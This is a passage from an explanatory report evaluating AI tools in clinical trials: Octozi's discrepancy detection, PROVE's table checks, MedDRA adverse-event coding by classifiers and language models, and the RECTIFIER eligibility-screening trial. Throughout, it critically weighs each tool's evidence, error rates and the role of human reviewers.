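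This could greatly change the result. If the ten reviewers using the spreadsheet had together correctly passed another 100 clean rows, their correct results would rise from 34 to 134, and Octozi's advantage would fall from sixfold to about 1.5-fold. Purri and colleagues do not explain what made an entry count as reviewed. The number of discrepancies found is a safer measure because it does not depend on how they counted clean entries. In five hours of combined work, the reviewers found 29 discrepancies with the spreadsheet and 96 with Octozi, or 3.3 times as many.

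### Precision when discrepancies are rarer

The team had put discrepancies into 10 per cent of the data points, but about half of the entries that the reviewers classified contained one (34 of 75 in the spreadsheet and 108 of 224 in Octozi). This is probably partly because Octozi sorts likely discrepancies to the top of the list and likely clean entries to the bottom. An entry may also have contained several data points. If each entry had six, and each data point had a 10 per cent chance of containing a discrepancy, about 47 per cent of entries would contain at least one.

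The precision of 93.2 per cent would be lower if discrepancies made up a smaller share of the entries. With Octozi, the reviewers found 88.9 per cent of the discrepancies and wrongly flagged 7 of 116 clean entries, or 6.0 per cent. At the same rates, 1,000 entries with 100 discrepancies would produce about 89 correct flags and 54 false ones. Precision would then be about 62 per cent, so more than one query in three would be unnecessary. With only 10 discrepancies per 1,000 entries, precision would drop to about 13 per cent.

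These estimates may be too pessimistic. If Octozi put the most suspicious entries first, the clean entries that reviewers saw were probably harder than most to recognise as clean. Reviewers would then wrongly flag fewer ordinary clean entries. A sponsor could settle this by testing the tool on randomly selected entries from one of its own trials.

### Other explanations for the improvement

All ten reviewers used the spreadsheet first, so they had practised looking for discrepancies for half an hour before they opened Octozi. They were also better prepared for the Octozi session, with a tutorial and a training dataset that contained known discrepancies. If half of them had started with Octozi, the team could have separated the effect of the tool from the effect of practice. Practice alone is unlikely to have tripled the number of discrepancies that experienced reviewers found, but it may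 account for part of the gain.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from AI. The reviewers liked having the relevant information on one screen, but an ordinary display of each patient's data could provide this without a language model. A fair comparison would have included Octozi's screen with the flags turned off. Programmed checks might also have caught some of the seeded discrepancies, such as a medicine that ended before the event it supposedly treated.

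The artificial data gave the team a correct answer for every entry, which real trials seldom provide. *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference* also used seeded errors to measure detection and repair, and its results on the original datasets are only descriptive because no trusted clean version existed. But seeded errors include only the kinds that someone anticipated. The company had developed Octozi's rules with expert reviewers, and three experts then helped choose the six types of discrepancy, so the test may have suited the tool better than a real trial would. Assembling the patients at random might also have lowered the reviewers' scores. If the editing left an odd combination of illness and medicine, a reviewer who reasonably flagged it would have been marked wrong.

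Octozi has a commercial interest in the result, as does Debiopharm, a Swiss pharmaceutical company whose innovation fund has invested in it. No independent group seems to have repeated the experiment. Of the claimed saving of $5.1 million per trial, $4.4 million comes from locking the database five days earlier. The experiment did not measure those five days; a panel of three medical monitors estimated them. In the same calculation, the time to database lock falls by 13.6 per cent, but the paper's abstract mentions 33 per cent.

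### The software alone and with reviewers

Octozi's detection software alone had higher recall than the reviewers who used it (97.5 against 88.9 per cent) but lower precision (77.2 against 93.2 per cent). If the software had classified the reviewers' 224 entries at those rates, it would have found 105 of the 108 discrepancies and raised 31 false flags. The reviewers ended with 96 correct flags and 7 false ones, so they may have dismissed 24 false flags and 9 correct ones.

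This reconstruction is uncertain because Purri and colleagues do not report which flags the reviewers rejected, and may have measured the software on a different sample with a different share of discrepancies. If the reconstruction is roughly right, human review spared the sites many unnecessary queries but left more errors in the data. Whether that was worthwhile depends on what the nine discrepancies were. A sponsor could protect itself by having a second person check rejected flags on serious events, since there would be few of them.

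The reviewers' knowledge seems to have helped. The more experienced reviewers gained up to 28 additional correct results with Octozi, compared with 12 for the less experienced, although ten people are too few to establish a pattern. The software used models derived from Llama 4, from 2025, and a current model might well detect more discrepancies.

Saama's *Keeping the Human in the Loop* describes a similar arrangement in a commercial product. A data manager accepts or rejects each of the software's predictions, then approves, rejects or holds the query text. The piece does not report how often data managers reject a prediction or how many discrepancies the software misses.

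In such a system, data managers accept or reject the software's flags, so they may not see a discrepancy that the software overlooks. Octozi's sorting creates a related risk, because a reviewer who runs out of time will not reach the entries at the bottom of the list. To measure what the software misses, data managers need to read a random sample of the entries it did not flag, preferably before they see its ranking.

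### PROVE: a language model that does not make the final decision

Another way to limit a language model's errors is to have it interpret words and have an ordinary program make the decision. Lu, Zheng and Han (2026), who work for the drug companies Daiichi Sankyo and Bristol Myers Squibb, tested this approach with a tool called PROVE in *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation*. PROVE is for a later stage than Octozi, after statisticians have turned the trial data into tables, figures and listings for regulators.

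The language model identifies what each row of a table reports, for example that two differently worded rows both give the number of tumours that shrank. A program then does the arithmetic. If a table shows that 12 of 80 participants had nausea, the program recalculates the percentage and compares it with the printed one. It can also check that related tables use the same number of participants. A reviewer can trace each finding to the table cell and the rule that produced it to see what is wrong.

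The researchers simulated ten sets of results from a lung cancer trial and put 15 errors into each. When the tables used the expected labels, the program found every error without a language model. The researchers then reworded some labels without changing their meaning. Without the language model, average recall fell to between 52.7 and 58.8 per cent, depending on how the program matched the labels. With the language model, recall was 99.3 per cent and there were no false flags. The only error missed involved the counts behind a survival curve.

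Seven biostatisticians each reviewed one of the sets without AI, although they could write their own checks in statistical software. On average they found 46.7 per cent of the errors, and 52.6 per cent of their flags were correct. The comparison puts them at a disadvantage because they had only 15 minutes to an hour for the task, whereas companies often have a second programmer produce important results independently. They also often marked a suspicious value near the altered one, which counted as a false flag.

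The recall of 99.3 per cent applies only to the kinds of error PROVE has rules for, because the researchers chose the errors from those kinds. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to add rules based on errors from real trials. A misread label could also lead the program to compare the wrong rows, making the result useless even though the arithmetic is correct.

Data managers could use the same division of labour on site data when a date or number settles the question. A language model might recognise that "stopped the antibiotic on Tuesday" refers to the end of a treatment, and a program could compare that date with the one on the form. No calculation can establish whether the antibiotic was a sensible choice for a chest infection, so a medical reviewer would still have to judge many of the discrepancies Octozi was built to find.

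### Checking the data against medical records

Octozi checks the sponsor's collected data for contradictions. It cannot detect a plausible value that someone copied wrongly from a medical record if nothing else in the data contradicts it. Sponsors have traditionally looked for such errors through source data verification, in which a monitor compares the trial database with the original records at the site.

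Copying data from source records seems to introduce far more errors than later processing. *Quantifying Data Quality for Clinical Trials Using Electronic Data Capture* reports an average of 14 errors per 10,000 fields in published comparisons between case report forms and databases, and 976 per 10,000 in comparisons between source records and databases. The source-record comparisons came mostly from patient registries and may overstate the problem in trials.

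Even so, verification by people has changed few conclusions relative to the work it takes. Applied Clinical Trials (2013) cites an analysis by TransCelerate, an association of drug companies, in which only 2.4 per cent of queries came from source data verification of critical data. *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* describes a trial in which verification was slow, expensive and not necessarily free of errors. The verification did not change the main conclusions, but it uncovered additional CT scan data that affected a secondary outcome.

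Some of the errors that people find concern safety. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* reports that monitors spent 594 days visiting 63 sites in 2014 and raised 3,253 queries. Quality control of 7,686 key data points found 36 errors, a rate of 0.47 per cent. But 30 of the 36 were in the reporting of serious adverse events, of which there were 571. A low average error rate can therefore look reassuring even when the errors are concentrated in the most important data.

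The most informative recent evidence comes from I-SPY COVID, a trial of 11 drug arms in 1,111 people with severe COVID-19. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the trial ran without verification during the pandemic. Instead, site staff completed a short daily checklist of important medical events, and a group of intensive care physicians reviewed safety across the sites. After the arms closed, a funder required extensive verification, which let the researchers see what the trial had missed.

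Monitors checked 340,532 data fields from 333 participants, which led to changes in 1,234 fields, or 0.36 per cent. The changes moved nine dates of recovery, by a median of two days, and added two adverse events that appeared nowhere else in the database. Neither event seemed related to a trial drug, and no conclusion about any of the drugs changed. The work took 61,073 hours and cost $6.1 million, or almost $5,000 per corrected field.

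Abbasi and colleagues ran the trial themselves and had an interest in showing that its data were sound. The sites and monitors also chose which participants to check, so the sample was not random. Still, the result makes it hard to justify checking every field by hand. It also suggests that the number of discrepancies a tool finds is a poor measure of its value, since hundreds of corrections may leave a trial's results unchanged.

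Preventing errors may be cheaper than finding them. At I-SPY COVID sites that began to transfer laboratory results and medication data automatically from hospital records, the error rate fell from 0.37 to 0.29 per cent. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other improvements at the sites may have contributed, and only a small part of the data was transferred automatically.

Automatic transfer did not ensure that anyone acted on the results. One participant taking narsoplimab had raised liver enzymes, which the protocol listed as an event of special interest for the drug. The values were already in the database, but the site completed an adverse event form only after a monitor asked for it during later verification. The investigator then judged that the drug had possibly caused the event. A fixed rule comparing new laboratory values with reported adverse events could have raised the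 query as soon as the results arrived.

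## Coding adverse events to the MedDRA dictionary

Errors in translating a site's description of an adverse event into a MedDRA term are hard to notice because a wrong term is still a valid entry, whereas a wrong onset date may contradict the date of the first dose. Readers of the final safety tables also see only the coded terms. Software has done the simplest part of this coding for years, and language models can now attempt most of the rest.

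### The five levels of MedDRA

Coders call the reported wording the verbatim. For participant 0417, the verbatim was "raised liver enzymes", which a coder could map to MedDRA terms as follows.

| Level | Term | What the level is for |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest level term | Hepatic enzyme increased | The entry a coder selects, often one of several synonyms |
| Preferred term | Hepatic enzyme increased | One medical concept, the usual unit for counting |
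| High level term | Liver function analyses | A group of related preferred terms |
| High level group term | Hepatobiliary investigations | A broader group |
| System organ class | Investigations | One of 27 top categories |

The first two rows have the same wording because every preferred term also exists as a lowest level term. The coder chooses only the lowest level term, and the dictionary supplies the other four levels. A lecture by the International Society of Pharmacovigilance (ISoP, 2017) assigns the two lower levels to coding and the three upper ones to analysis.

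The coder first has to choose a lowest level term, and MedDRA version 26.1 had more than 78,000 current ones, according to Garmann, Samdal and colleagues (2025) in *Strategies and Challenges in Coding Ambiguous Information Using MedDRA®*. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Guidance on MedDRA version upgrade* (2007) notes that a new version of the dictionary comes out every half year.

The top level can mislead people who do not know the dictionary. MedDRA places some preferred terms in two or more classes. For example, influenza is both an infection and a respiratory disorder. But test results appear only under Investigations. If participant 0417 develops jaundice two days after her blood test, the jaundice goes under Hepatobiliary disorders, while her enzyme result is under Investigations. A physician who looked only at Hepatobiliary disorders would miss the enzyme result.

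### Exact matching, classifiers and language models

The oldest automatic method looks up the reporter's verbatim term in the dictionary. Veeva's *Code MedDRA Terms*, the manual for a commercial safety database, describes software that codes an event when the words match a MedDRA term or a synonym the company has defined. If nothing matches, a person searches the dictionary by hand, as Oracle's *Code an adverse event term* also describes. As with other fixed rules, a tester can inspect every entry in the synonym list.

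Exact matching fails on small variations in wording. *CTG-DB* (2026) describes a database built from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry, where adverse events appear in 138,032 distinct wordings. Its developers tried exact matching first and then fuzzy matching, which accepts close matches. Of the distinct wordings for the conditions under study, 10.5 per cent matched MedDRA exactly and fuzzy matching added 43.8 per cent, which left almost half without a code. Fuzzy matching handles misspellings well, as it does additions such as "Nausea G1" (grade 1 nausea). But similar spelling is a poor guide to medical meaning, since "hypotension" and "hypertension" differ by only two letters.

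A machine-learning classifier, trained on events that people have already coded, scores each possible term and proposes the highest-scoring one. It can learn that "threw up twice" means vomiting even though the two share no words. It does badly on terms that were rare in its training data, and it has no examples of terms added in the latest version of MedDRA.

The third method splits the work between a search program and a language model. The search program usually relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent phrases so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers. It retrieves perhaps 20 or 100 candidate terms, and the language model reads the verbatim and chooses among them. An ordinary program can then reject any answer that is not on the list, which keeps invented terms out of the coding. If a language model writes terms freely instead, somebody has to map them to the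 dictionary afterwards. *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset* (2026), which used a language model to extract adverse events from text, warns that this mapping can introduce further errors. In the two-part method, however, the language model cannot choose the right term if the search did not retrieve it.

### Thresholds for sending a term to a coder

A sponsor can use the scores from classifiers and search programs to decide which terms a person sees. Suppose a trial has 9,000 adverse events, and 6,000 of them match the dictionary or an approved synonym. A classifier scores the other 3,000. The sponsor lets it code the events that score at or above a threshold and sends the rest to a coder, who needs a minute for each. These figures are illustrative.

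| | Threshold of 0.90 | Threshold of 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Events the software codes | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Wrong codes among them | 60 (3 per cent) | 12 (1 per cent) |
| Events sent to the coder | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Coder's time | 17 hours | 30 hours |

With the higher threshold, 13 hours of a coder's work would prevent 48 errors only if the coder made no mistakes. Garmann and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two trained coders worked on events from HIV trials and a committee found 12 per cent of the codes inaccurate. At that rate, the coder would make 96 errors on the 800 extra events, compared with the software's 48. Before choosing a threshold, a sponsor therefore needs to know how often its coders miscode the same kind of event.

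It also needs to check that the scores match how often the codes are right. If a score of 0.90 is supposed to indicate a 90 per cent chance of being right, about nine in ten codes with that score should be right on the sponsor's own data. Even well-calibrated scores are reliable only across a group of events, and the score for a single event can be badly wrong.

### An abbreviation with two meanings

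"MI" on an adverse event form can mean myocardial infarction (a heart attack) or mitral insufficiency (a leaking heart valve). *Introduction to MedDRA*, a set of training slides (Sharma, 2021), uses it as an example of an ambiguous abbreviation. Both conditions fall under cardiac disorders at the system organ class level, the highest in MedDRA, so confusing them would not change the totals at that level.

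None of the three automatic methods can determine the correct code for "MI". If the synonym list defines "MI" as a heart attack, exact matching will immediately code it as one. If 98 of the last 100 uses of "MI" were heart attacks, a classifier might give that meaning a score of 0.98, which passes both thresholds in the table. A language model might make a good guess based on an aspirin prescription in the participant's file, but according to Sharma, the sponsor may code only what the site reported and must seek clarification when that is unclear.

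So the site has to be asked what "MI" stands for, and the query should not suggest an answer. If the site doesn't know, the coder chooses a term no more specific than the sponsor's information supports. Sharma gives the example of a glucose result reported without units. It is coded as "Glucose abnormal" because the number alone does not show whether the level was high or low. An unresolved "MI" would similarly need a broader cardiac term.

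The sponsor can easily prevent this error with a list of ambiguous abbreviations that the software must refer to a person, whatever the score.

### Twelve liver events under four terms

Two codes can each be defensible and still cause trouble together. Suppose that 12 participants on a drug have similar rises in liver enzymes, and that the sponsor's physicians look more closely at any preferred term with at least five events. (The threshold of five is again illustrative.)

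| Preferred term | Events |
|---|---|
| Alanine aminotransferase increased | 3 |
| Hepatic enzyme increased | 3 |
| Transaminases increased | 3 |
| Liver function test abnormal | 3 |

No term reaches five, so nobody looks. Under a single term, the same 12 events would have stood out.

Some of this spread in terms may come from the sites. If one investigator names the enzyme and another writes "abnormal LFTs", a coder who follows their wording will choose different terms. Better coding therefore cannot remove the problem entirely, and analysts also count related terms together. In the presentation *FDA Medical Queries (FMQs)*, FDA medical officer Proestel warns that failing to group terms can lead to missed safety signals. He gives the example of insomnia, which MedDRA divides into initial insomnia, middle insomnia and early morning awakening. RAPS (2025) reports that when FDA reviewers find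 a difference between treatment arms in such a grouping, they are expected to check whether a few terms account for it or many terms each contribute a little.

Software can help build the groups, but the threshold matters here too. *Automated Generation of Custom MedDRA Queries Using SafeTerm Medical Map* (2025) tests a program that collects terms similar in meaning to a given concept and compares its groups with 104 made by the FDA. At moderate thresholds, the program found more than 95 per cent of the FDA's terms. In the range the developers call optimal, it found about 50 per cent, and a third of the terms it collected were right. A group with two of the four liver terms would contain six of the 12 events. The developers sensibly recommend starting with a lower threshold and letting the user narrow the results.

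Grouping MedDRA terms cannot recover an event that a coder has placed outside the group. If a site writes "very tired, liver tests up" and the coder enters only "Fatigue", no liver query will find the raised liver tests.

### How well automatic coding performs

The most detailed recent test on MedDRA itself is a Japanese study, *Improving MedDRA/J Coding Accuracy with a Fine-Tuned Text Embedding Model* (Wada, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025). It used records from the drug company Shionogi, some of whose staff took part in the study. The researchers removed the pairs of wording and code that already appeared in the Japanese edition of MedDRA, which left 71,813 pairs that would be hard to code by exact matching. They kept 10,664 of these for testing and scored the results at MedDRA's lowest level, the strictest one.

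Their search program listed 20 candidate codes for each wording, and these lists contained 90.8 per cent of the codes the company had assigned. A simple comparison of shared characters found 51.5 per cent of them. Most of the improvement came from the company's past coding, which the team added to the dictionary as extra entries. Without those entries, an off-the-shelf embedding model reached 63.6 per cent, and further training on MedDRA terms added little.

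Wada and colleagues then gave language models 195 hard cases in which the right term ranked between 20th and 100th. GPT-4o moved the right term into the top 20 in 69.5 per cent of these cases, and a smaller model that a company could run on its own computers did so in 44.9 per cent. These models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. But about 5 per cent of the right terms were missing even from the top 100, so no language model could have chosen them.

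A figure of 90.8 per cent for the top 20 means that a coder who reads 20 suggestions will usually find the company's code among them. It does not mean that the program could code nine events in ten by itself. The study supports using the program as a search tool, with a person choosing the code. The study is also limited because the wordings were partly the staff's rephrasing of what reporters had written, and because no one has yet tested the program on another company's data.

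Most tests in which a language model chooses the final code use systems other than MedDRA. *Large language models as medical code selectors* tested 33 models on 437 Brazilian Portuguese expressions. Each model received the expressions with search results and chose codes from the International Classification of Primary Care. Twenty-eight models scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, and ten scored above 0.85. That classification has a small fraction as many terms as MedDRA, so the same models would probably score lower when choosing among MedDRA's lowest level terms.

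*Large language models for extraction of OPS-codes from operative reports* compared two versions of GPT with surgeons and professional coders at assigning German procedure codes to 100 reports of brain tumour surgery. The surgeons and professional coders coded 99 to 100 per cent of the reports sufficiently, compared with 78 to 89 per cent for the GPT models. On a stricter standard of optimal coding, the professional coders reached 94 per cent and the surgeons made the most errors, which suggests that medical knowledge was not enough without knowledge of the code system.

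### How often people agree

Human coders do much worse when the wording is ambiguous. Garmann and colleagues chose 11 ambiguous reports from the Norwegian register of adverse drug reactions and gave them to 26 of the 33 people who code such reports in the country's public sector. Only 36 per cent of the answers contained exactly the set of preferred terms that the researchers had agreed with a MedDRA trainer. Because the reports were difficult and the scoring was strict, the result is weak evidence of how well people code routine events.

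The types of error matter more than the total. In 30 per cent of the answers, the coder replaced an expected term with a different one. In 18 per cent, the coder left something out without replacing it, and in 6 per cent, added an unnecessary term.

One report concerned a patient with raised liver enzymes, a raised INR (a measure of how slowly blood clots) and a low platelet count, who turned out to have been drinking alcohol while taking a supplement. The standard answer had four terms, two of them for individual enzymes. Coding both enzymes as "Hepatic enzyme increased" would lose some detail, but leaving out the INR would change the medical meaning, because slow clotting can indicate that the liver is failing and not merely irritated. In interviews, coders' reasoning about what had caused an event helped to explain omissions. For example, a coder who blamed the alcohol might leave out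 findings that a safety physician would want to see.

Wada and colleagues did not report errors by medical consequence, and neither did the two studies of other code systems. A sponsor therefore cannot tell from the overall scores whether the software mostly confuses neighbouring terms or sometimes codes a serious event as a trivial one. To find out, the sponsor would have to read the software's errors on its own data.

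The coders in Norway also could not reliably tell which reports they were likely to get wrong, since their difficulty ratings did not match their results. In the study of HIV trials, by contrast, inaccurate codes were more common among the events that coders had rated as difficult. Relying only on coders to refer their own doubtful cases to a colleague is therefore risky for a sponsor.

### Agreement and correctness

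Wada and colleagues measured how often the program found the code that Shionogi's staff had chosen. If the staff had habitually miscoded a certain wording, the program would have picked up the mistake from the added entries, and repeating it would have counted as correct. Agreement can also understate quality, because when two neighbouring terms are both acceptable, the software's choice counts as an error if the staff chose the other term.

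*Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* describes a way to work around past coding errors in a different field, medical device regulation. Earlier research had found that manufacturers often miscoded reports of device problems. The researchers had a language model code the reports again, following the FDA's instructions and without seeing the original codes. A disagreement between the original and new codes shows which reports someone should check, but not which code is right.

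To measure correctness, a sponsor needs qualified coders to code a sample independently, without seeing the software's choice or the earlier code, and then settle their differences. Garmann and colleagues did roughly this to produce their standard. They started with 12 reports and never agreed on one, which described headaches, purple lumps and a spot resembling skin cancer. A good test set should therefore allow several acceptable codes for some events and include others for which the only right action is to ask the site.

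### What the Points to Consider document requires

The main guide for coders is *MedDRA Term Selection: Points to Consider*, which ICH endorses and a working group updates every year. *Medical Coding Dictionary Management Maintenance* (2024), a good-practice chapter from the Society for Clinical Data Management, refers data managers to that guide for the coding itself.

Several of its principles limit what software may do. The coder should select the lowest level term that most accurately reflects the verbatim, cover all the reported information and add none. For a provisional diagnosis, the preferred option is to code both the diagnosis and the symptoms, because the diagnosis may change while the symptoms will not. If a site reports "possible hepatitis with jaundice", software that returns a single term for each entry will omit either the hepatitis or the jaundice. On some questions the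 document gives a preferred and an alternative approach, and an organisation should choose one and apply it consistently.

The document also calls for human oversight of automatic coding, to make sure that the selected terms fully reflect the reported information and make medical sense. A qualified person should review term selection. The document defines a qualified person as someone with a medical background or training who has also been trained in MedDRA. The surgeons' results in the German study support the requirement for MedDRA training.

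It does not require this person to approve each event separately, or before the code takes effect. A sponsor could read it strictly, as the FDA's letter to Purolea would suggest, or follow CIOMS and have a coder check samples. But on either reading, a sponsor that lets software code events with no qualified reviewer would depart from the document.

### Which terms need individual review

A sponsor can code routine events without individual review if a qualified coder has approved the pairing of wording and term in advance. "Headache" means the same in every participant's file, so reviewing it each time adds almost nothing. Suppose the 6,000 matched events in the earlier example use only 700 distinct wordings. At 20 seconds each, a coder can approve all the pairings in about four hours, whereas confirming every event would take 33. The coder would need to review the affected pairings when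 a new version of MedDRA comes out, and someone should still check samples in case the software is set up wrongly.

The case is weaker for letting a classifier or language model code new wordings by itself. The published studies on MedDRA do not show how often a model's first choice is correct on current trial data, or how often its errors change the medical meaning. For now, a coder should approve each new pairing before the software reuses it. A sponsor that has measured its own tool against independently coded events could relax this requirement for minor, non-serious events with high scores.

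Some events should go to a person whatever the score:

- ambiguous abbreviations and wordings that conflict with the reported values
- entries with several symptoms, or with a provisional diagnosis
- serious events, and those that the protocol lists as being of special interest

The first group often also needs an answer from the site. The third is checked more because an error would be serious than because one is likely. A trial may have only a few dozen such events, and comparing each verbatim term with its code takes very little time.

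## The RECTIFIER trial of eligibility screening

Octozi and the MedDRA coding tools work on data from people already in a trial. Eligibility screening comes earlier and determines who enters the trial. A screening error can therefore keep someone out, leaving no entry in the trial database for a data manager to query.

The best evidence on AI in this work comes from a randomised trial of RECTIFIER. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Massachusetts, built the tool around OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Patients in the AI arm enrolled at almost twice the rate of those staff screened by hand. Staff checked the patients RECTIFIER classified as eligible, but apparently not the ones it ruled out.

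### Finding, checking and confirming

Before participant 0417 joined the cholesterol trial, someone had to find her, perhaps by searching the hospital's records for adults with high cholesterol. A coordinator then checked her chart against the protocol's inclusion criteria, all of which a participant must meet, and its exclusion criteria, such as active liver disease, any one of which rules a person out. The investigator then confirmed her eligibility after talking to her, examining her and reviewing new blood tests. Software can help find candidates and check their charts before anyone contacts them, but the investigator can't confirm eligibility without seeing the patient.

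US rules make the investigator responsible for that last step. Under 21 CFR 312.60, an investigator in a trial of an investigational drug must follow the protocol, protect participants' rights, safety and welfare, and obtain their informed consent. Enrolling an ineligible person breaches the protocol regardless of who read the chart, so blaming the software would not excuse an investigator, just as it did not excuse Purolea. In 2009 guidance for investigators, the FDA listed assessing inclusion and exclusion criteria among the tasks that sites had delegated to people who were not suitably qualified.

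ICH E6(R3) leads to much the same result, because giving someone an experimental drug is one of the medical decisions it assigns to a qualified physician. The investigator may delegate chart reading but remains responsible for it.

A patient's chart may show that she joined a trial in 2022, but it cannot establish that she consents to this one. To consent, she has to learn what the trial involves, have a chance to ask questions, and agree freely.

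Some clinical judgement is also missing from the record. RECTIFIER screened patients for COPILOT-HF, a trial comparing two ways of managing heart failure medicines remotely. *Rationale and Design of the Cooperative Program for ImpLementation of Optimal Therapy* (Blood, Unlu and colleagues, 2026) gives the trial's last exclusion criterion as a physician's opinion that the remote programme is inappropriate for the patient. A cardiologist may know, but never have written down, that a patient gets confused about doses on the telephone.

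### How RECTIFIER searches the notes

Unlu, Shin and colleagues (2024) described RECTIFIER in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Enabled Generative Pre-Trained Transformer 4 (GPT-4) Performance*. At the time, COPILOT-HF had six inclusion and 17 exclusion criteria. An ordinary database query could reliably check ten of these 23, such as age and blood pressure. RECTIFIER handles the other 13, which depended on what doctors and nurses had written.

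1. A program collects the patient's notes from the past two years, about 120 on average, and cuts them into overlapping passages of up to 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words).
2. An embedding model converts each passage into numbers, as in the MedDRA search tools.
3. The same model converts a question about one criterion, and the program picks the three passages with the most similar numbers.
4. GPT-4 receives the question and those three passages and answers "yes" or "no".

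The program repeats the last two steps for each criterion, and no answer affects the next one.

GPT-4 receives only a small part of the chart, so its answer can fit the passages it was given but be wrong about the patient. When the researchers tried shorter passages, the system sometimes recorded a patient as having severe valve disease because the passages left out the valve replacement. It also treated a patient as still taking ambrisentan, a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs, because it had missed the note that the drug was stopped. Longer passages reduced such errors. Sending GPT-4 the whole chart might reduce them further, but skipping the retrieval step would cost about 150 times as much, according to slides by Blood (2025) in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Trials*.

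Asking the questions separately cost about 10 cents per patient. Combining the exclusion questions into one prompt cut the cost to 2 cents, but recall (called sensitivity in medical papers) fell from 92.3 to 73.7 per cent. The cheaper version would therefore have missed more than a quarter of the eligible patients.

### The accuracy study of 2024

Unlu and colleagues first tested RECTIFIER on patients whom staff had already screened. An expert clinician read the charts without seeing the earlier answers, and her or his answers served as the standard. On whether a patient had symptomatic heart failure, RECTIFIER agreed with the expert in 97.9 per cent of cases and the staff in 91.7 per cent. (Answering "yes" for everyone would have scored 83 per cent, because most of these patients had it.)

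On each of the twelve exclusion criteria, both RECTIFIER and the staff were right at least 98 per cent of the time. These figures are less impressive than they look because most of the conditions were rare. For example, only one patient in 1,418 was pregnant or breastfeeding, so the study provides almost no evidence of how reliably either method would notice a pregnancy.

Small error rates on single questions also add up when a patient's eligibility depends on many answers. If each of 13 independent answers is right 99.4 per cent of the time, all 13 will be right for only about 92 per cent of patients. RECTIFIER's accuracy on overall eligibility was 92.7 per cent, compared with 89.1 per cent for staff.

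The expert classified 1,162 patients as eligible and 347 as ineligible. At the published rates, RECTIFIER wrongly ruled out about 90 of the eligible patients, compared with about 115 for the staff. It wrongly passed about 21 of the ineligible patients, compared with about 57 for the staff. RECTIFIER's advantage was therefore mostly that it passed fewer ineligible patients, who would have gone through another check anyway.

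One disagreement shows what the expert standard can miss. An older woman with obesity had breathlessness on exertion, swollen legs and raised pressures in her heart. Her doctor had written that she did not have heart failure because a blood marker was normal, and the study staff followed the note. RECTIFIER classified her as having heart failure, and the researchers agreed because the marker is unreliable in people with obesity. They could not tell how GPT-4 had reached the answer. Even if the answer was right, someone would need to speak to her doctor before a stranger called her about a heart failure trial.

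The study relied on one expert, one hospital system and a 2023 version of GPT-4, so its accuracy figures are now mostly of historical interest. But it compared RECTIFIER's rejections with an expert's answers, which the later randomised trial did not do.

### The randomised trial

HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025) reports on the randomised trial, which appeared as a research letter in JAMA on 17 February 2025. A database query first selected people with heart failure who met the criteria it could check. The researchers then randomly assigned 4,476 of them to manual or AI-assisted screening. According to Blood's slides, staff had the same number of hours each week to screen each group.

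In the manual arm, staff read the charts themselves. In the other arm, RECTIFIER went through the notes first, and staff then gave a short, rapid review to the charts it had assessed as eligible, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds*. The trial's registration, as copied in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Manual Versus AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Screening Using Large-Language Models (MAPS-LLM)*, likewise describes an "abbreviated final review by study staff". Neither account mentions a review of the charts that RECTIFIER had rejected, so staff appear to have checked only the charts it assessed as eligible.

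Patients from both arms who passed screening went into one pool. Navigators, who are trained staff but not clinicians, called them without knowing how each patient had been screened.

| | Manual screening | RECTIFIER and short review |
|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 2,234 | 2,242 |
| Found eligible | 284 (12.7 per cent) | 458 (20.4 per cent) |
| Enrolled | 19 (0.9 per cent) | 35 (1.6 per cent) |

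The subdistribution hazard ratio for being found eligible was 1.78. This measure compares how fast an outcome accumulates in two groups when another outcome, here being found ineligible, can prevent it. Patients were found eligible at a 78 per cent higher rate in the AI arm. This does not mean that RECTIFIER's answers were 78 per cent more accurate, or that 78 per cent more of the patients were actually eligible.

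Most of the gain seems to have come from screening more charts. Blood's slides give eligibility rates in the manual arm of 21.7 per cent for women and 21.6 per cent for men, although only 12.7 per cent of the whole arm were found eligible. These figures are consistent only if the rates by sex leave out many patients, presumably those whose screening was unfinished. If so, staff completed about 1,300 of the 2,234 charts in the manual arm. The same calculation gives more than 2,000 of 2,242 in the AI arm, where the rates by sex were 20.7 and 21.4 per cent.

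On this reading, a finished chart was about equally likely to be judged eligible in either arm. RECTIFIER let staff screen far more people in the same hours, without finding many more eligible patients per chart or applying a much looser standard. This fits the accuracy study, where RECTIFIER and the staff had similar recall.

The enrolment result is less certain because it rests on 54 people. Unlu, the lead author, said AI could almost halve the time a trial takes to complete enrolment. That might be true where reading charts is the slowest step. But more than nine in ten eligible patients in each arm did not enrol, so in many trials the slowest step may be reaching people and persuading them to take part.

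According to the disclosures, Unlu, Blood and Samuel Aronson, the other senior author, hold recently acquired equity in the company AIwithCare. Blood also lists a pending patent on using retrieval with medical data. Random assignment and navigators who did not know the screening method protect the comparison from some of the resulting bias, but replication by an independent group at another hospital would make it more convincing.

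### Wrong inclusion and wrong exclusion

If RECTIFIER wrongly passes a patient, several later steps can still catch the error. In COPILOT-HF, a member of staff verifies eligibility, and the programme then tells the patient's own doctors that it plans to invite the patient. The doctors can object if they think the patient is unsuitable, and the patient can decline or mention something missing from the notes.

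These checks are weaker than they sound because the programme goes ahead unless a doctor objects, so a doctor who never opens the message has the same effect as one who approves. Staff who read a chart quickly, knowing that software has already passed it, may also be prone to automation bias. Mass General Brigham's *Artificial Intelligence Accurately Screens Heart Failure Patients for Clinical Trial Eligibility* recommends that clinicians continue to make a final check of people deemed eligible when AI does the screening.

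The consequences of wrongly including a patient depend on the trial. COPILOT-HF uses established medicines, and pharmacists adjust the doses under supervision. In participant 0417's trial, someone with undetected liver disease might receive a new drug that injures the liver. The investigator would need fresh blood tests before the first dose, no matter how well the software had performed.

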